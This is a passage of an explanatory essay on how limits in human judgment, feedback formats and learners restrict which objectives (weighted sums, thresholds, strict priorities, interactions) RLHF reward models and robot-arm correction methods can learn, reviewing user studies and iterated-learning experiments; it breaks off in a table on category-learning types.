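# How the limits of human judgment restrict the goals that feedback can convey

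## Goals, feedback and the steps between them

People teach AI systems and robots what to aim for largely by reacting to what the systems do. Someone straightens a cup that a robot arm is tilting, picks the better of two chatbot answers, or gives an answer four points out of five, and a learning system infers a goal from these reactions. Researchers use this indirect method because many goals cannot be written as a formula. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg: it is unclear how to define success in terms of the robot's sensor readings. The objective is what a person wants a system to achieve, including limits and priorities. Feedback is any signal the person gives about the system's behaviour.

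Suppose an assistant answers medical questions, and its owner wants helpful answers, but none above a certain risk to the patient. She cares about two features of an answer (measurable aspects of behaviour): its helpfulness, h, and its risk, d. People who make requests like hers can mean quite different things mathematically.

### Four shapes of objective

She may only want a sensible balance. Then her objective is a weighted sum of features:

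R = w₁h − w₂d

R is a reward function, which gives each behaviour a number, higher for better. The weights w₁ and w₂ set how much each feature counts. Under a weighted sum, enough helpfulness can always outweigh any amount of risk. Much research on robots that learn from people assumes from the start that the reward is a weighted sum. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is one example.

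Or she may mean what she literally said, that there is a limit. A threshold is a value of a feature at which behaviour changes from acceptable to unacceptable:

an answer is acceptable only if d ≤ c

If an answer's risk d is below c, only its helpfulness matters, but an answer with a risk above c is rejected however helpful it is. A single reward function can still express this rule by subtracting a large penalty whenever d exceeds c, though how large the penalty must be depends on the values involved.

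A more anxious owner might hold that no gain in helpfulness ever makes up for added risk. That is a strict priority:

A beats B if d(A) < d(B), or if d(A) = d(B) and h(A) > h(B)

A strict priority is called lexicographic because dictionaries order words the same way, comparing second letters only when the first letters match. An owner with a strict priority always cares which of two acceptable answers is safer, while an owner with a threshold does not.

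Finally, the importance of one feature may depend on the value of another, which is an interaction. A risky suggestion probably does more harm in an answer that sounds certain than in one that tells the reader to ask a pharmacist first. With u for how certain the answer sounds:

R = w₁h − w₂d − w₃ud

The same amount of risk now costs more as u rises, and no fixed weight on risk alone can reproduce that.

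Real objectives mix these. *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences* (Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar, 2022) describes clinicians who want to shrink a tumour while keeping the patient's average white blood cell count above five, and represents this goal as two reward functions in strict priority. The first is the average count, capped at five so that a higher average adds no reward. If two treatments tie on the first, the one that leaves the smaller tumour ranks higher. The owner of the medical assistant could write her request the same way, with the limit on risk first and helpfulness as the tie-breaker.

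In general, no single reward function can represent a strict priority, such as putting safety before helpfulness. Suppose risk and helpfulness both vary continuously. At each level of risk, the rewards for the least and most helpful answers are the ends of an interval. Intervals for different risk levels cannot overlap, because the safer answer must always score higher. Each interval contains at least one fraction, which no other interval can share. But a continuous scale has more levels of risk than there are fractions, so no reward function can meet these requirements.

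Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, reach a similar conclusion for uncertain outcomes. Under their "Safety First" axiom, one outcome is so bad that any gamble with a chance of it, however small, is worse than every safe alternative. Adding even a tiny chance of this disaster to the better of two safe options therefore makes it worse than the other, so no probability of disaster makes the two equally good. The standard theory that justifies maximising one expected number requires such a probability to exist.

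If annotators grade risk and helpfulness in ten steps each, a heavy enough weight on risk has the same effect as a strict priority. The impossibility matters in practice when the features are fine-grained, or when the person will accept no probability of harm. Few owners can hold that last position, since any assistant that answers anything has some chance of doing harm.

### Corrections, comparisons and ratings

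In a correction, the person changes the behaviour directly, such as by editing the assistant's answer or moving a robot's arm by hand. In a pairwise comparison, the person judges which of two outputs is better. In a rating, the person gives one output a number. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) compares these by the options they give the person: any change to the behaviour for a correction, one of two behaviours for a comparison, and a number within a fixed range for a rating.

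The idea of treating feedback as a choice comes from *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020). The learner assumes that the person probably picked the option with the highest reward, so it learns from how that option differs from the ones she passed over. In the paper's example, a robot has to get past a rug. If a person compares two paths to the goal, one across the rug and one around it, her choice gives information about the rug but none about the goal. Likewise, comparing two medical answers with equal risk gives no information about how the owner weighs risk, no matter how carefully she compares them.

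A person who gives a correction never sees the alternatives laid out. When someone pushes a robot arm at one moment, the learner has to spread the push smoothly over the rest of the movement and treat the resulting path as better than the paths other pushes would have produced. Larian and colleagues use a simpler reading, in which the corrected path is only assumed to be better than the original. If the person never errs and the objective is a weighted sum, each comparison or correction becomes one inequality on the weights. For example, if an owner picks the safer and less helpful of two answers, her choice implies that w₂/w₁, the weight on risk divided by the weight on helpfulness, is at least the helpfulness she gave up divided by the risk she avoided.

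The rater may have rejected the riskier answer simply because its risk exceeded the limit c. A learner built on weighted sums cannot represent such a limit, so it treats her refusal as a penalty on risk that enough benefit elsewhere could outweigh.

### How a reward model learns from comparisons

For chatbots, the best-known way of using comparisons is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps. First, developers train a language model until it can respond to users' questions. Second, they collect preferences from annotators, the people who compare or rate outputs to produce training data, and use them to fit a reward model, which is a reward function learned from human feedback. Third, the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and developers adjust the language model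 to make high-scoring answers more likely. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), this last step usually maximizes the expected reward minus a penalty for differing from the starting model. Without the penalty, training can find answers that score well but are not good.

RLHF is now one part of a longer process. Lambert places it alongside training on example answers and a newer kind of reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result. That leaves human preferences mostly for qualities that are hard to quantify.

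The modern version goes back to Christiano and colleagues, who showed people pairs of video clips one or two seconds long and asked which was better. A person who could never demonstrate a backflip with a simulated robot can still recognise one, and that was the attraction. Their reward model rested on an older statistical tool, the Bradley–Terry model, which remains the standard. It gives each output a score r and assumes that the chance of preferring one output depends only on the difference between two scores:

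P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If answer A scores 3 and answer B scores 2, the model predicts that a person will choose A about 73% of the time, because 1/(1 + exp(−1)) is about 0.73. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Scores of 103 and 102 would also give 73%, because only the difference matters. A reward model's score therefore has no natural zero and no built-in threshold between acceptable and unacceptable answers.

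Fitting uses the formula in reverse, to infer scores from recorded choices. The reward model is typically a language model with an extra output that produces one number. It scores both answers in a comparison, and the formula turns the gap between the scores into a predicted chance of each choice. The loss is minus the logarithm of the predicted chance of the person's actual choice. With the gap of 1 above, the loss is 0.31 if she chose A and 1.31 if she chose B. Training adjusts the scores to lower the total loss over many comparisons. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences.

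If 73 of 100 annotators prefer A to B, the best-fitting gap between their scores is about 1. If all 100 do, no finite gap is large enough, and training on that pair keeps widening the gap for as long as it continues. The size of the gap therefore reflects how consistently people choose, not how strongly they feel. If all 100 annotators prefer A, the record is the same whether they find B slightly clumsy or dangerous.

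The model also assumes that people who prefer A to B and B to C will mostly prefer A to C. Raheja and Pochhi note that real preferences violate both this assumption and the assumption that only score differences matter. The formula also fails when people attend to some features and overlook others. Christiano and colleagues addressed one flaw by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random, since human raters make some mistakes even when the better option is obvious.

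Training still produces scores when the data break the assumptions. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that training then aims for the scores whose predicted choices are closest to the real ones, on average over the pairs in the data. Because of this averaging, if few comparisons pair an option within the owner's limit on risk with one beyond it, errors on those comparisons add very little to the reward model's training loss.

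### Where an objective can get lost

Between the owner's wish and the trained assistant there are four places where the objective can disappear, and they call for different repairs.

A person who gives feedback to convey a goal, or an annotator working for her, may be unable to judge the model's output. An annotator who knows no pharmacology reads two answers about a painkiller and does not notice that one recommends a dangerous dose. Information about the goal is lost here at the judging step, so a better learning algorithm would not fix the problem, but having a pharmacist judge the answers would.

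A person may also judge correctly but fail to express the judgment. She may know that an answer is too risky but be unable to write a safe version, or she may correct the dose and forget the accompanying warning. Corrections are especially prone to this because the person has to produce a new alternative. In a loss in expression, the form of feedback could have conveyed what she knew, and more time, practice or a better tool might have helped her convey it.

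A loss in the form happens when the person gives the best answer available to her but the format can't record what she meant. If both answers are over the limit, a comparison still produces a winner, and, as Lambert points out, the chosen answer is often only better than the alternative shown, not correct. This loss can also happen after she has answered. Annotators often mark how much better one answer is, sometimes on an eight-point scale, but developers commonly reduce this to a plain "A won" before training. Meta used the strength of preference in training Llama 2, then dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing returns. Developers can detect a loss in the form by letting the same person say the same thing another way, for instance in a written comment.

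Last, the record may be adequate but the learner unable to represent what is in it. A weighted sum cannot represent an interaction unless someone has supplied the combined feature, and a learner with no feature for risk cannot represent any of the four shapes. A large neural network can represent far more, and can in principle approximate a sharp drop at a limit, but it still has to output one number. Hüyük and colleagues construct a case that no single score can represent. In a version of it for the medical assistant, the owner puts risk first but ignores small differences in it. Answer A is slightly riskier and much more helpful than B, and B is slightly riskier and much more helpful than C, so she prefers A to B and B to C. But the difference in risk between A and C is big enough for her to notice, so she prefers C to A. Scores would have to put A above B, B above C and C above A, which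 is impossible. A different learner could do better with the same records.

Only judgment and expression are limits of the person. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) draws a related division by considering separately what makes feedback good for the human, for the interface and for the model. It places expressiveness, meaning how well feedback communicates a person's intentions, on the human side. That makes sense for designing a pleasant interface, but for diagnosis it understates the role of the form of feedback. If someone knows exactly what she wants but has only two buttons to say it with, the buttons limit what her feedback can convey.

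### The hypothesis and what would count against it

The hypothesis is that people systematically under-communicate certain objectives. They judge one feature at a time more easily than several together, and their answers are coarse. If so, feedback should convey a weighted sum of a few features fairly well but convey thresholds, strict priorities and interactions badly, and the cause should lie in how people judge or how they express their judgments.

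The last clause matters most, because a trained system that ignores a limit is weak evidence about people. The same failure would appear even if a flawless annotator had pressed the same two buttons. To support the hypothesis, a study has to use a form of feedback that can convey the objective and a learner that can learn it, keep both fixed, and show that real people do worse as the objective's shape changes.

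Several findings would count against the claim that human judgment restricts which goals feedback can convey. Simulated users with perfect judgment might fail to convey the same objectives, which would suggest that the cause is the form of feedback or the learner. The same people might easily convey a limit if they could write it down. Or people might convey plain weighted sums just as badly, which would mean that their judgments are noisy in general, not only for limits and priorities.

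Strict priority could also separate two parts of the hypothesis, because such an objective may be among the easiest for a person to apply but among the hardest for a single score to represent. Hüyük and colleagues cite a body of research in which people reason lexicographically. This is plausible, since comparing options on the most important feature and stopping there takes less effort than weighing every feature.

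## Correcting a robot arm by hand

Robot arms are a good place to start testing the hypothesis, because experimenters can choose the objective, show it to the participants, and then check how much of it the robot learns. Suppose a robot is carrying a cup of coffee from a person to a table. It keeps the cup upright, but carries it so high that it would break if dropped. The person pushes the arm down.

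The most common kind of controller gives way to such a push and then returns to the planned path, so she would have to keep pushing. In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) instead treated the push as evidence that the robot has the wrong objective. In their first user study, ten people corrected an arm that was making one mistake, such as tilting a cup or passing over a laptop. They used less force and spent less time pushing when the arm learned from their pushes than when it merely gave way. They rated the learning arm's understanding of what they wanted at 5.1 out of 7, against 1.7 for the other arm. People can therefore correct a single weight quite easily, but correction becomes harder when one push changes several features.

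### From a push to new weights

The robot plans whichever path scores highest on a weighted sum. For the cup, this could be:

R = −w_tilt × tilt − w_height × height − length

Tilt, height and length are totals over the whole path, on comparable scales, and the two weights set how heavily the robot penalises tilt and height. When the person pushes, the robot first constructs a corrected path. It keeps both ends of the planned path where they were, moves the pushed point to its new position, and bends the points on either side to follow. Then it compares the two paths and adjusts each weight:

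new weight = old weight + α × (feature on planned path − feature on corrected path)

The constant α controls how far one push can move the weights. If the corrected path runs lower than the planned one, the penalty on height goes up, and the robot immediately replans with the new weights. Losey and colleagues derived the rule by looking for weights that maximize the difference between the corrected path's reward and the planned path's, minus a penalty for moving the weights away from their starting values.

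This rule treats every change as intentional. Suppose both penalties should be 0.5, but the robot starts with 0.5 on tilt and 0 on height. The person's push lowers the height from 0.8 to 0.5, but her wrist turns and raises the tilt from 0.1 to 0.2. With α = 1, the height penalty rises by 0.3, as she wanted, but the tilt penalty falls by 0.1. The robot now gives less weight to not spilling coffee, and she will have to undo that with another push.

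Losey and colleagues instead update only the weight of the feature that changed most, assuming it is the one the person meant to correct.

| | Penalty on tilt | Penalty on height |
|---|---|---|
| Before the push | 0.5 | 0 |
| After updating every weight | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| After updating only the feature that changed most | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The alternative fails when an unintended change is larger than the intended one. If a clumsier push had lowered the height by only 0.1 and raised the tilt by 0.2, the robot would have cut the penalty on tilt to 0.3 and learned nothing about height. The alternative can also discard changes the person intended. If she lowers the arm by 0.3 and straightens the cup by 0.2 in the same movement, the robot learns only about height. This loss is limited because the robot applies the rule again at every moment of a push, and a different feature can change most each time.

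Losey and colleagues first compared the two rules on simulated people who knew exactly which path they wanted. The rules worked equally well when the person was perfectly steady. Another simulated person tended to pull the cup towards her body by accident while lowering it. She had to correct the robot for an average of 5.24 timesteps when it updated every weight, but only 3.56 when it updated one at a time. An unsteady hand is therefore enough to give one-at-a-time updating an advantage, even when the person's judgment is perfect.

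### The study with twelve people

In the second user study, twelve people from the University of California, Berkeley, worked with a robot arm with seven joints. Eleven had technical backgrounds, and none had used the robot before. The robot updated either every weight or one at a time, and it started with either one wrong weight or two. Each person tried all four combinations. In the easier task, with one wrong weight, the arm carried the cup too high above the table. In the harder task, with two, it also held the cup at the wrong angle.

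Before each task, the experimenters showed participants the robot's initial path and the path it should take instead. They also explained which features the robot represented and which update rule it was using, but did not tell anyone to push in a particular way.

With two wrong weights, one-at-a-time updating was clearly better. The final weights were closer to the true ones, and the path the robot would plan from them was better in both height and tilt. With one wrong weight, the overall match between learned and true weights did not differ significantly. One-at-a-time updating protected the weight on tilt, which was right from the start, but the robot learned the distance to the table significantly worse (p < 0.001), the only thing participants needed to fix. One plausible reason is that the rule discarded the change in height whenever the tilt changed more.

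In both tasks, one-at-a-time updating moved the weights in the wrong direction less often. Participants rated it better at learning what they meant and reported having less to undo, though they did not feel significantly more successful as teachers. The force they applied and the time they spent pushing did not differ significantly between the conditions. With the two tasks combined, the arm's paths were about equally good under both rules.

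Losey and colleagues suggest that one-at-a-time updating helps more as the teaching task becomes more complex. They may be right, but they tested only two levels of complexity.

### The hand or the judgment

The experimenters varied how the robot updated its weights and let people push as they liked. In the abstract of an earlier version of the research, reprinted in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Anca Dragan Teaches Robots How to Behave* (2018), the researchers wrote that "users teaching one-at-a-time perform better". *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021) cites that version as showing that people more easily correct one feature at a time. But the robot may have made better use of the same pushes, or participants, who knew which rule it was using, may have adapted their pushes to it. The results do not separate these explanations, so they do not establish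 that people think about one feature at a time.

Participants also had very little to judge. The experimenters had chosen the weights and shown everyone the resulting path, so participants didn't have to decide how much extra tilt a lower path was worth. They only had to see where the arm departed from that path and move it back. The study therefore measures how well people can express a goal they have been shown, not whether they struggle to weigh several variables together.

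The unwanted tilting may well come from difficulty moving the arm by hand. Lowering the end of a seven-joint arm without turning the cup requires controlling position and angle together, and someone who knows the cup should stay upright can still tilt it. Researchers could check this by asking participants to say what they want to change before each push. If someone says "lower, at the same angle" and the cup still tilts, that would show she judged the correction properly but couldn't carry it out.

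Both tasks also used a weighted sum of three features, so the study cannot show whether people do worse at conveying limits, priorities or interactions.

### Allowing for what people cannot show

If a person's errors come from difficulty controlling the arm, a learner can allow for them. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, studied this with demonstrations, in which a person moves the robot through a whole task. In their example, a person wants an arm to carry coffee upright but has to steer it with a joystick, and her best attempt spills three quarters of the cup. What the robot learns from this attempt depends on which other movements it compares the attempt with. Jonnavittula and Losey call the movements that a person can make her choice set.

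Suppose the robot considers two equally likely rewards, one for spilling less coffee and one for spilling more. It compares her attempt with movements that spill none, a quarter, half or all of the coffee. In the standard model, the chance of choosing a movement is proportional to the exponential of its reward. If the reward changes by four units between spilling nothing and spilling everything, the robot becomes 88% sure that she wanted to spill the coffee. If it compares the same attempt only with spilling everything, it becomes 73% sure that she wanted to keep the cup upright.

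Jonnavittula and Losey proved that if a person always picks the best movement available to her, a robot that overestimates her options can become certain of the wrong reward. They also proved that a robot that underestimates her options may learn nothing, because if it assumes the movement she made was the only one available, every reward explains that movement equally well. For a robot carrying hot coffee, learning nothing is probably better than becoming certain of the wrong reward.

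Waiting for people to reveal their limits would take too long, because they are trying to do well. In one calculation, a person can either tilt the cup or flip it over, and usually does the better of the two. Even after fifty demonstrations, the chance that she has ever flipped it is at most 29%. The robot therefore invents alternatives that are similar to her movement or simpler. It adds small random errors, and looks for movements that need fewer joystick commands and for ones in which the commands change less.

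Ten students tested the method by steering a seven-joint arm with a two-axis joystick. The experimenters made good control difficult or impossible in each of three tasks. In one, moving the arm across the table also tilted the cup. From three to five demonstrations per task, the robot estimated the true weights more accurately than a robot that assumed people could demonstrate anything or one that considered only random errors. The interface had kept the students from fully showing the goal, but the method recovered much of the missing information from the same movements.

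Assuming that people fall short of what they want can cause errors when they have full control. Someone may carry a cup 30 centimetres from a laptop because that is far enough. A robot that makes this assumption may infer that she was trying to stay further away, and it will then keep a greater distance than she wanted.

### Teaching one missing feature

Sometimes the learner loses the information in a correction. If a robot has no feature for tilt and someone straightens the cup, it will still attribute the correction to the features it has. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) gives an example in which the robot wrongly changes its weight on the distance to the table. The paper's remedy is to estimate how well the known features explain a push, and to learn less from a push that they explain badly. This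 stops the robot from learning something false, but doesn't teach it about tilt.

The robot that Bobu and colleagues built then asks the person about the missing feature. To teach it distance from a laptop, she starts with the arm above the laptop, where the feature is strongest, and moves it away until she is comfortable with the distance, a movement they call a feature trace. On the assumption that the feature mostly gets weaker along the way, the robot treats every pair of points on the trace as a pairwise comparison. A trace with 39 points, about the average in their experiments on a real arm, gives 741 comparisons. A small neural network learns the feature from these with the Bradley–Terry formula. Further terms in the training loss encourage the feature to have one value at the start of every trace and another at the end. The robot then uses the original push to set the new feature's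 weight.

Because of the pandemic, the user study took place in a simulator. Twelve people with technical backgrounds practiced dragging the arm with a cursor, then gave ten traces for each of three features: height above the table, distance from a laptop, and distance from a person, weighted more heavily in front of the person than at the side. The robot learned far better features from these traces than a random network would give. The errors did not differ significantly from those of features taught by the researchers (p = 0.096), though with twelve people a real difference could easily go undetected.

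The third of these features contains an interaction, because how much distance matters depends on direction. People may therefore be able to convey an interaction when they can teach it by itself, but the statistics pool all three features, so they do not show how well people taught this one. Participants mostly complained about the controls. One wrote, "I know what it wants, but the interface makes it difficult", which describes a loss in expression.

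Bobu and colleagues then built complete reward functions from the participants' features. These came closer to the true reward than a neural network that learned everything from expert demonstrations on the real arm. However, experts supplied the pushes that set the weights, so the participants only defined each feature separately and never had to balance one against another, which should be the hard part if the hypothesis is right.

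### Moving the objects instead

Even a skilled person cannot convey some objectives by pushing a robot arm. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, give the example of keeping a cup on the table away from a laptop. Moving the arm does not change the distance between the two objects, so no correction of the arm can express this objective. Their method lets the person move objects in a virtual scene while the robot repeats the same motion, so the new scene can only be better because of the object that moved.

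In one test, a cup stood beside the laptop, and the robot had to learn that only the laptop mattered. None of the models learned this from arm movements, because moving away from the laptop also meant moving away from the cup. When the traces came from moving the laptop instead, one model learned roughly the right feature.

In another test, the robot was supposed to avoid the laptop only while carrying an open cup. Here the researchers used arm movements and added examples with a closed cup, which they marked as showing no preference. Bobu and colleagues' original method has no information about whether the cup is open, so it learned the same feature for both cups. Two models that represent the objects and their properties as a network had close to zero error for the closed cup.

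Ngui and colleagues made all the movements themselves and knew what they were trying to teach, so the failures in their tests come from the form of the feedback or from the learner. They still plan to study whether ordinary users would think of moving the laptop.

### Telling people what the robot is unsure about

A robot can also represent a feature but give it the wrong weight, because the person's demonstrations don't make clear how much it matters to her. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) assume that a feature varies little between demonstrations when people deliberately control it. If the distance to a laptop varies widely, the person may not care about it, or she may care but have been busy keeping the mug upright. The robot cannot tell which from the demonstrations alone. Their robot identifies such features, tells the person which one it is uncertain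 about, and asks for more demonstrations.

Twelve people tried this with a real arm. The experimenters told them all four aims (an upright mug, a low path, and a safe distance from both the laptop and any people) and repeated these before each condition. The robot then did one of three things before collecting new demonstrations:

- It asked for them without further comment.
- It first performed the task as it currently understood it.
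- It named the feature it was unsure about, which the experimenters made sure was the right one.

When the robot named the feature, the new demonstrations improved the learned reward by 0.021, on a scale where 1 is the full range of rewards among the test movements. In the other conditions it got worse, by 0.018 without comment and by 0.016 after a performance.

The gain is small, and it depends on how the robot used the demonstrations. After naming a feature, the robot assumed that the person had focused on it, so it learned little about the other three features from the new demonstrations. Without this adjustment, the reward got worse by 0.017 even when the robot had named the feature. When Merker and colleagues made the same adjustment in all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant. Participants did not find the task significantly less demanding. Five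 preferred the robot that named the feature, five preferred the one that performed first, and two preferred no guidance.

When the robot named one feature, the other three varied more, even though participants knew that all four mattered. This is consistent with people being able to control only so much at once, though it does not show whether the limit is attention or dexterity. After watching the robot perform, participants also often misidentified the feature it had wrong. Since they knew the aims and had seen the behaviour, this looks like a failure of judgment, and it is the best evidence for one in these experiments with robot arms.

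However, the study does not show how often people neglect a feature on their own, because the researchers supplied the initial demonstrations, including the gap that participants had to fill.

### Deciding whether to push at all

People have to decide that a robot needs correcting before they correct it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, asked sixty people to supervise a robot arm whose task was to put coloured shapes into holes of the same colour. Each person watched 64 attempts. The arm headed for the right hole in 75% of attempts for half of the participants, and in 25% for the other half.

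People let 11.3% of the bad robot's mistakes pass, compared with 2.8% of the good robot's. They also interfered with 9.8% of the good robot's correct attempts, compared with 2.0% of the bad robot's. Everyone had the same very simple objective, so the complexity of the goal cannot explain the difference.

The researchers had predicted the opposite pattern. They suggest that people hold a good robot to a higher standard and are more lenient with a bad one. Tiredness is probably not the explanation, because although the bad robot needed three times as many corrections, people missed more corrections in the first half of the session than in the second. Whatever the cause, a robot that treats the absence of a correction as approval will learn some of its mistakes as correct behaviour. Harder pushes were only slightly more precise, so the force of a push is not a dependable guide to its precision.

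A robot can also learn from when a person steps in. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, found that timing helped a robot infer, from the start of a push, where the person wanted the arm to go. The timing added little information about the finer constraints on the task.

In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) used 876 corrections from 120 people to learn how people value a robot's behaviour. In one version, they assumed that the corrected movement was better at each stage than the movement it replaced, but not that it was the best possible. They then tested whether the learned values pointed to the right target. A weighted sum of features did much worse than a small neural network, with an average mismatch of 1.57 against 0.07 (KL divergence, where zero is a perfect match).

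The same pushes therefore contained a good deal of information that a weighted sum could not extract. The participants only wanted to get each object to the right place. But the features described the arm's motion, such as its progress towards a possible target, and the relation between such features and success can be curved even when the goal is simple.

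## Passing a curve from one person to the next

Curves are hard for people to handle, as they are for weighted sums. The owner of the medical assistant might want answers of moderate length, because very short ones leave out warnings and few patients finish very long ones. Quality rises with length up to some point and falls beyond it. If she explains this to an annotator through examples, the annotator has to infer the curve, and people bring strong expectations to such tasks.

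In 2007 the psychologists Michael Kalish, Thomas Griffiths and Stephan Lewandowsky tested what happens when people pass a curve along. Each of their 288 students saw a horizontal blue bar on a screen and set a red bar to the height they thought went with it. In 50 training trials, a yellow bar then showed the correct height, and students who were off by more than 5% of the scale had to fix their answer. They got no feedback in 50 test trials, half of which used new blue bars. Each student's test answers were then used to train the next student, but the students didn't know this.

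The students formed 32 chains of nine. The first student in each chain learned a rising line, a falling line, a U shape or random pairs of lengths. Most chains settled on a rising line within a few students, and 28 ended with one. Three ended with a falling line, and one never settled. Only two of the eight chains that started with a falling line ended with one, and at least seven of the eight that started with a U shape ended with a rising line.

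If the blue bar stands for the amount of some feature and the red bar for how good the result is, "more is better" survives being passed on, while a relation that changes direction tends to get lost. The experiment did not include "best in the middle", which is the students' U upside down, but it would probably be passed on no more reliably than the U. *A rational model of function learning* (Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues, 2015) reviews decades of experiments in which people had more trouble with relations that change direction than with ones that do not.

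The U seems to have split into two lines before it disappeared. Ferdinand and Zuidema, in *An experiment in iterated function learning*, point to a chain whose first three students seem to have been guessing between a rising line and a falling one. A U is a falling line joined to a rising one, so a student who forgets which half is which remembers both lines but has no way to choose between them.

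### Why the starting curve stops mattering

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, explain why a chain might behave this way. Each learner starts with a prior, the probability she gives each hypothesis before seeing any examples. She updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, picks a hypothesis at random according to the updated probabilities, and produces examples from it for the next learner. If all learners share the same prior, then as the chain grows, the chance that a learner holds a given hypothesis approaches its prior probability, almost regardless of how the chain began.

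Suppose there are only two hypotheses about answer length: longer is better, or moderate length is best. Everyone starts out 80% sure that longer is better. Each learner sees one example from the person before her, and it points to that person's belief 90% of the time. If the example points to moderate length, Bayes' rule gives:

P(moderate is best) = (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) ≈ 0.69

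If it points to longer answers, the probability is only 0.03. So when the person before her believes in moderate length, the learner also does with a probability of 0.9 × 0.69 + 0.1 × 0.03, or about 63%. When the person before her believes that longer is better, the learner has a 9% chance of believing in moderate length.

The table shows a chain that starts with an owner who wants moderate length. It compares learners who each see one example with learners who each see three.

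| Position in the chain | Believes in moderate length, one example | Believes in moderate length, three examples |
|---|---|---|
| First learner | 63% | 89% |
| Second | 43% | 80% |
| Third | 32% | 72% |
| Ninth | 20% | 42% |
| Very distant | 20% | 20% |

The figure stops falling at 20% because equal numbers of learners then switch in each direction. If 1,000 learners each see one example, and 800 believe that longer is better while 200 believe in moderate length, about 75 of their successors switch each way. More examples slow the drift but do not change where it ends, because the prior affects every step and the owner's wish enters the chain only once.

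The calculation depends on learners choosing hypotheses at random in proportion to their beliefs. Griffiths and Kalish also considered learners who always choose the likeliest hypothesis. In the case above, each such learner would believe whatever her one example pointed to, and the chain would end at 50% for each hypothesis, whatever anyone thought at the start. In other cases, a chain exaggerates a mild preference. If half of the examples fit both hypotheses equally well and the rest mislead 10% of the time, a hypothesis with a prior of 60% ends up with 92% of learners far along the chain, because everyone chooses the favourite when an example fits both.

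So the fact that 28 of 32 chains ended in a rising line doesn't show that students began 88% sure of one. That inference would also require everyone to have the same prior, which Navarro, Perfors and colleagues (2018), in *When Extremists Win*, consider unreasonable in many situations. The experiment shows that people lean towards rising lines, but only roughly how strongly.

### What one person loses

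Feedback usually passes through one or two people, not nine. An owner may judge the assistant's answers herself or teach an annotator to judge them. The first rows of the table are therefore the relevant ones. In those rows, feedback mostly conveys the owner's wish, even though everyone initially thought it unlikely.

Real learners also do worse on curves than on straight lines in a single step. Lucas and colleagues list the average errors of individual learners in several earlier experiments. In one, the error was 0.10 for a straight line and 0.24 for a quadratic curve, which changes direction once. In another, it was 0.18 for a line, 0.28 for a quadratic and 0.68 for a curve that goes up and down repeatedly. Some of this error comes from clumsiness in setting the response, but that part should be about the same for every curve. People still learn a good deal about quadratics. In a 1963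 study that Lucas and colleagues describe, people learned them better than random pairings and extended them sensibly to new values.

The students were also learning something new. An owner who wants answers of moderate length already knows this about herself, and nothing in the experiment suggests that she would forget it while rating. The bias is a greater danger for the annotator, who has to infer the owner's wish from examples and apply it to new answers. But if the owner could tell her the rule in a sentence, the annotator would also be better off than the students.

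The task may also partly explain the rising line. Ferdinand and Zuidema repeated the experiment online with eight chains, all starting from random pairs. Five seemed to settle on a rising line, after 2.4 people on average. In a questionnaire afterwards, some participants who had no idea what the relation was said they had just made the red bar as long as the blue one, which produces a perfect rising line. *Homogeneity of Memory Errors in Abstract Visual Pattern Recall* suggests more generally that a pattern may spread because it is easy to learn or because people guess it when they remember nothing. An annotator judging medical answers has no bar to copy, so her guesses could take a different form.

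People with more training may reproduce curves more faithfully. Ferdinand and Zuidema ran one further chain of nine graduate students in logic and cognitive science and told them the experiment was about learning functions. The students were keen to find the right answer, passed on complicated rules more accurately than the other participants, and showed no sign of settling on a rising line. This was only one chain, and the students differed from the other participants in motivation as well as training.

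Reward models usually learn from many annotators, whereas each student learned from one predecessor. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* describes an experiment in which information was passed on better when people learned once from each of two people than when they learned twice from the same person. The slips of several annotators should likewise cancel out, but a preference for "more is better" would not if they all had it.

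Seeing real results also helps. Thompson and Griffiths (2021), in *Human biases limit cumulative innovation*, asked 1,000 people in chains of ten to design arrowheads for a virtual hunt. The score was highest at one particular width and length and fell off in every direction, so the goal was "best in the middle". Each person glimpsed the previous arrowhead, redrew it from memory, then tried four variations and saw how they scored. Another 250 people only redrew arrowheads, which showed which design people drift towards without scores.

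With scores, the arrowheads ended up about a third of the way from that typical design to the best one. The average score was 950 when the best design was closest to the typical one and 856 when it was furthest away. People's bias therefore lowered their scores, but the goal still influenced their designs. Participants also had an easier task than the students with the bars, because they only had to pass on a good arrowhead, not the whole curve. An owner could similarly show an annotator an answer of the right length, but the annotator would still have to guess how quickly quality falls as answers get shorter or longer.

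### Sharp rules and the six category types

Research on how people learn categories is more relevant to thresholds, because people give each item a label instead of a height. In 1961 the psychologists Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins compared how easily people learn categories of objects with three features, such as colour, shape and size. Each feature has two values, so there are eight objects, and each category contains four. There are 70 such categories, but they reduce to six types if the features are treated as interchangeable.

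| Type | Example of a rule | Difficulty in 1961 |
|---|---|---|
| I | Black | Easiest |
| II | Black and round, or white and square | Second easiest |
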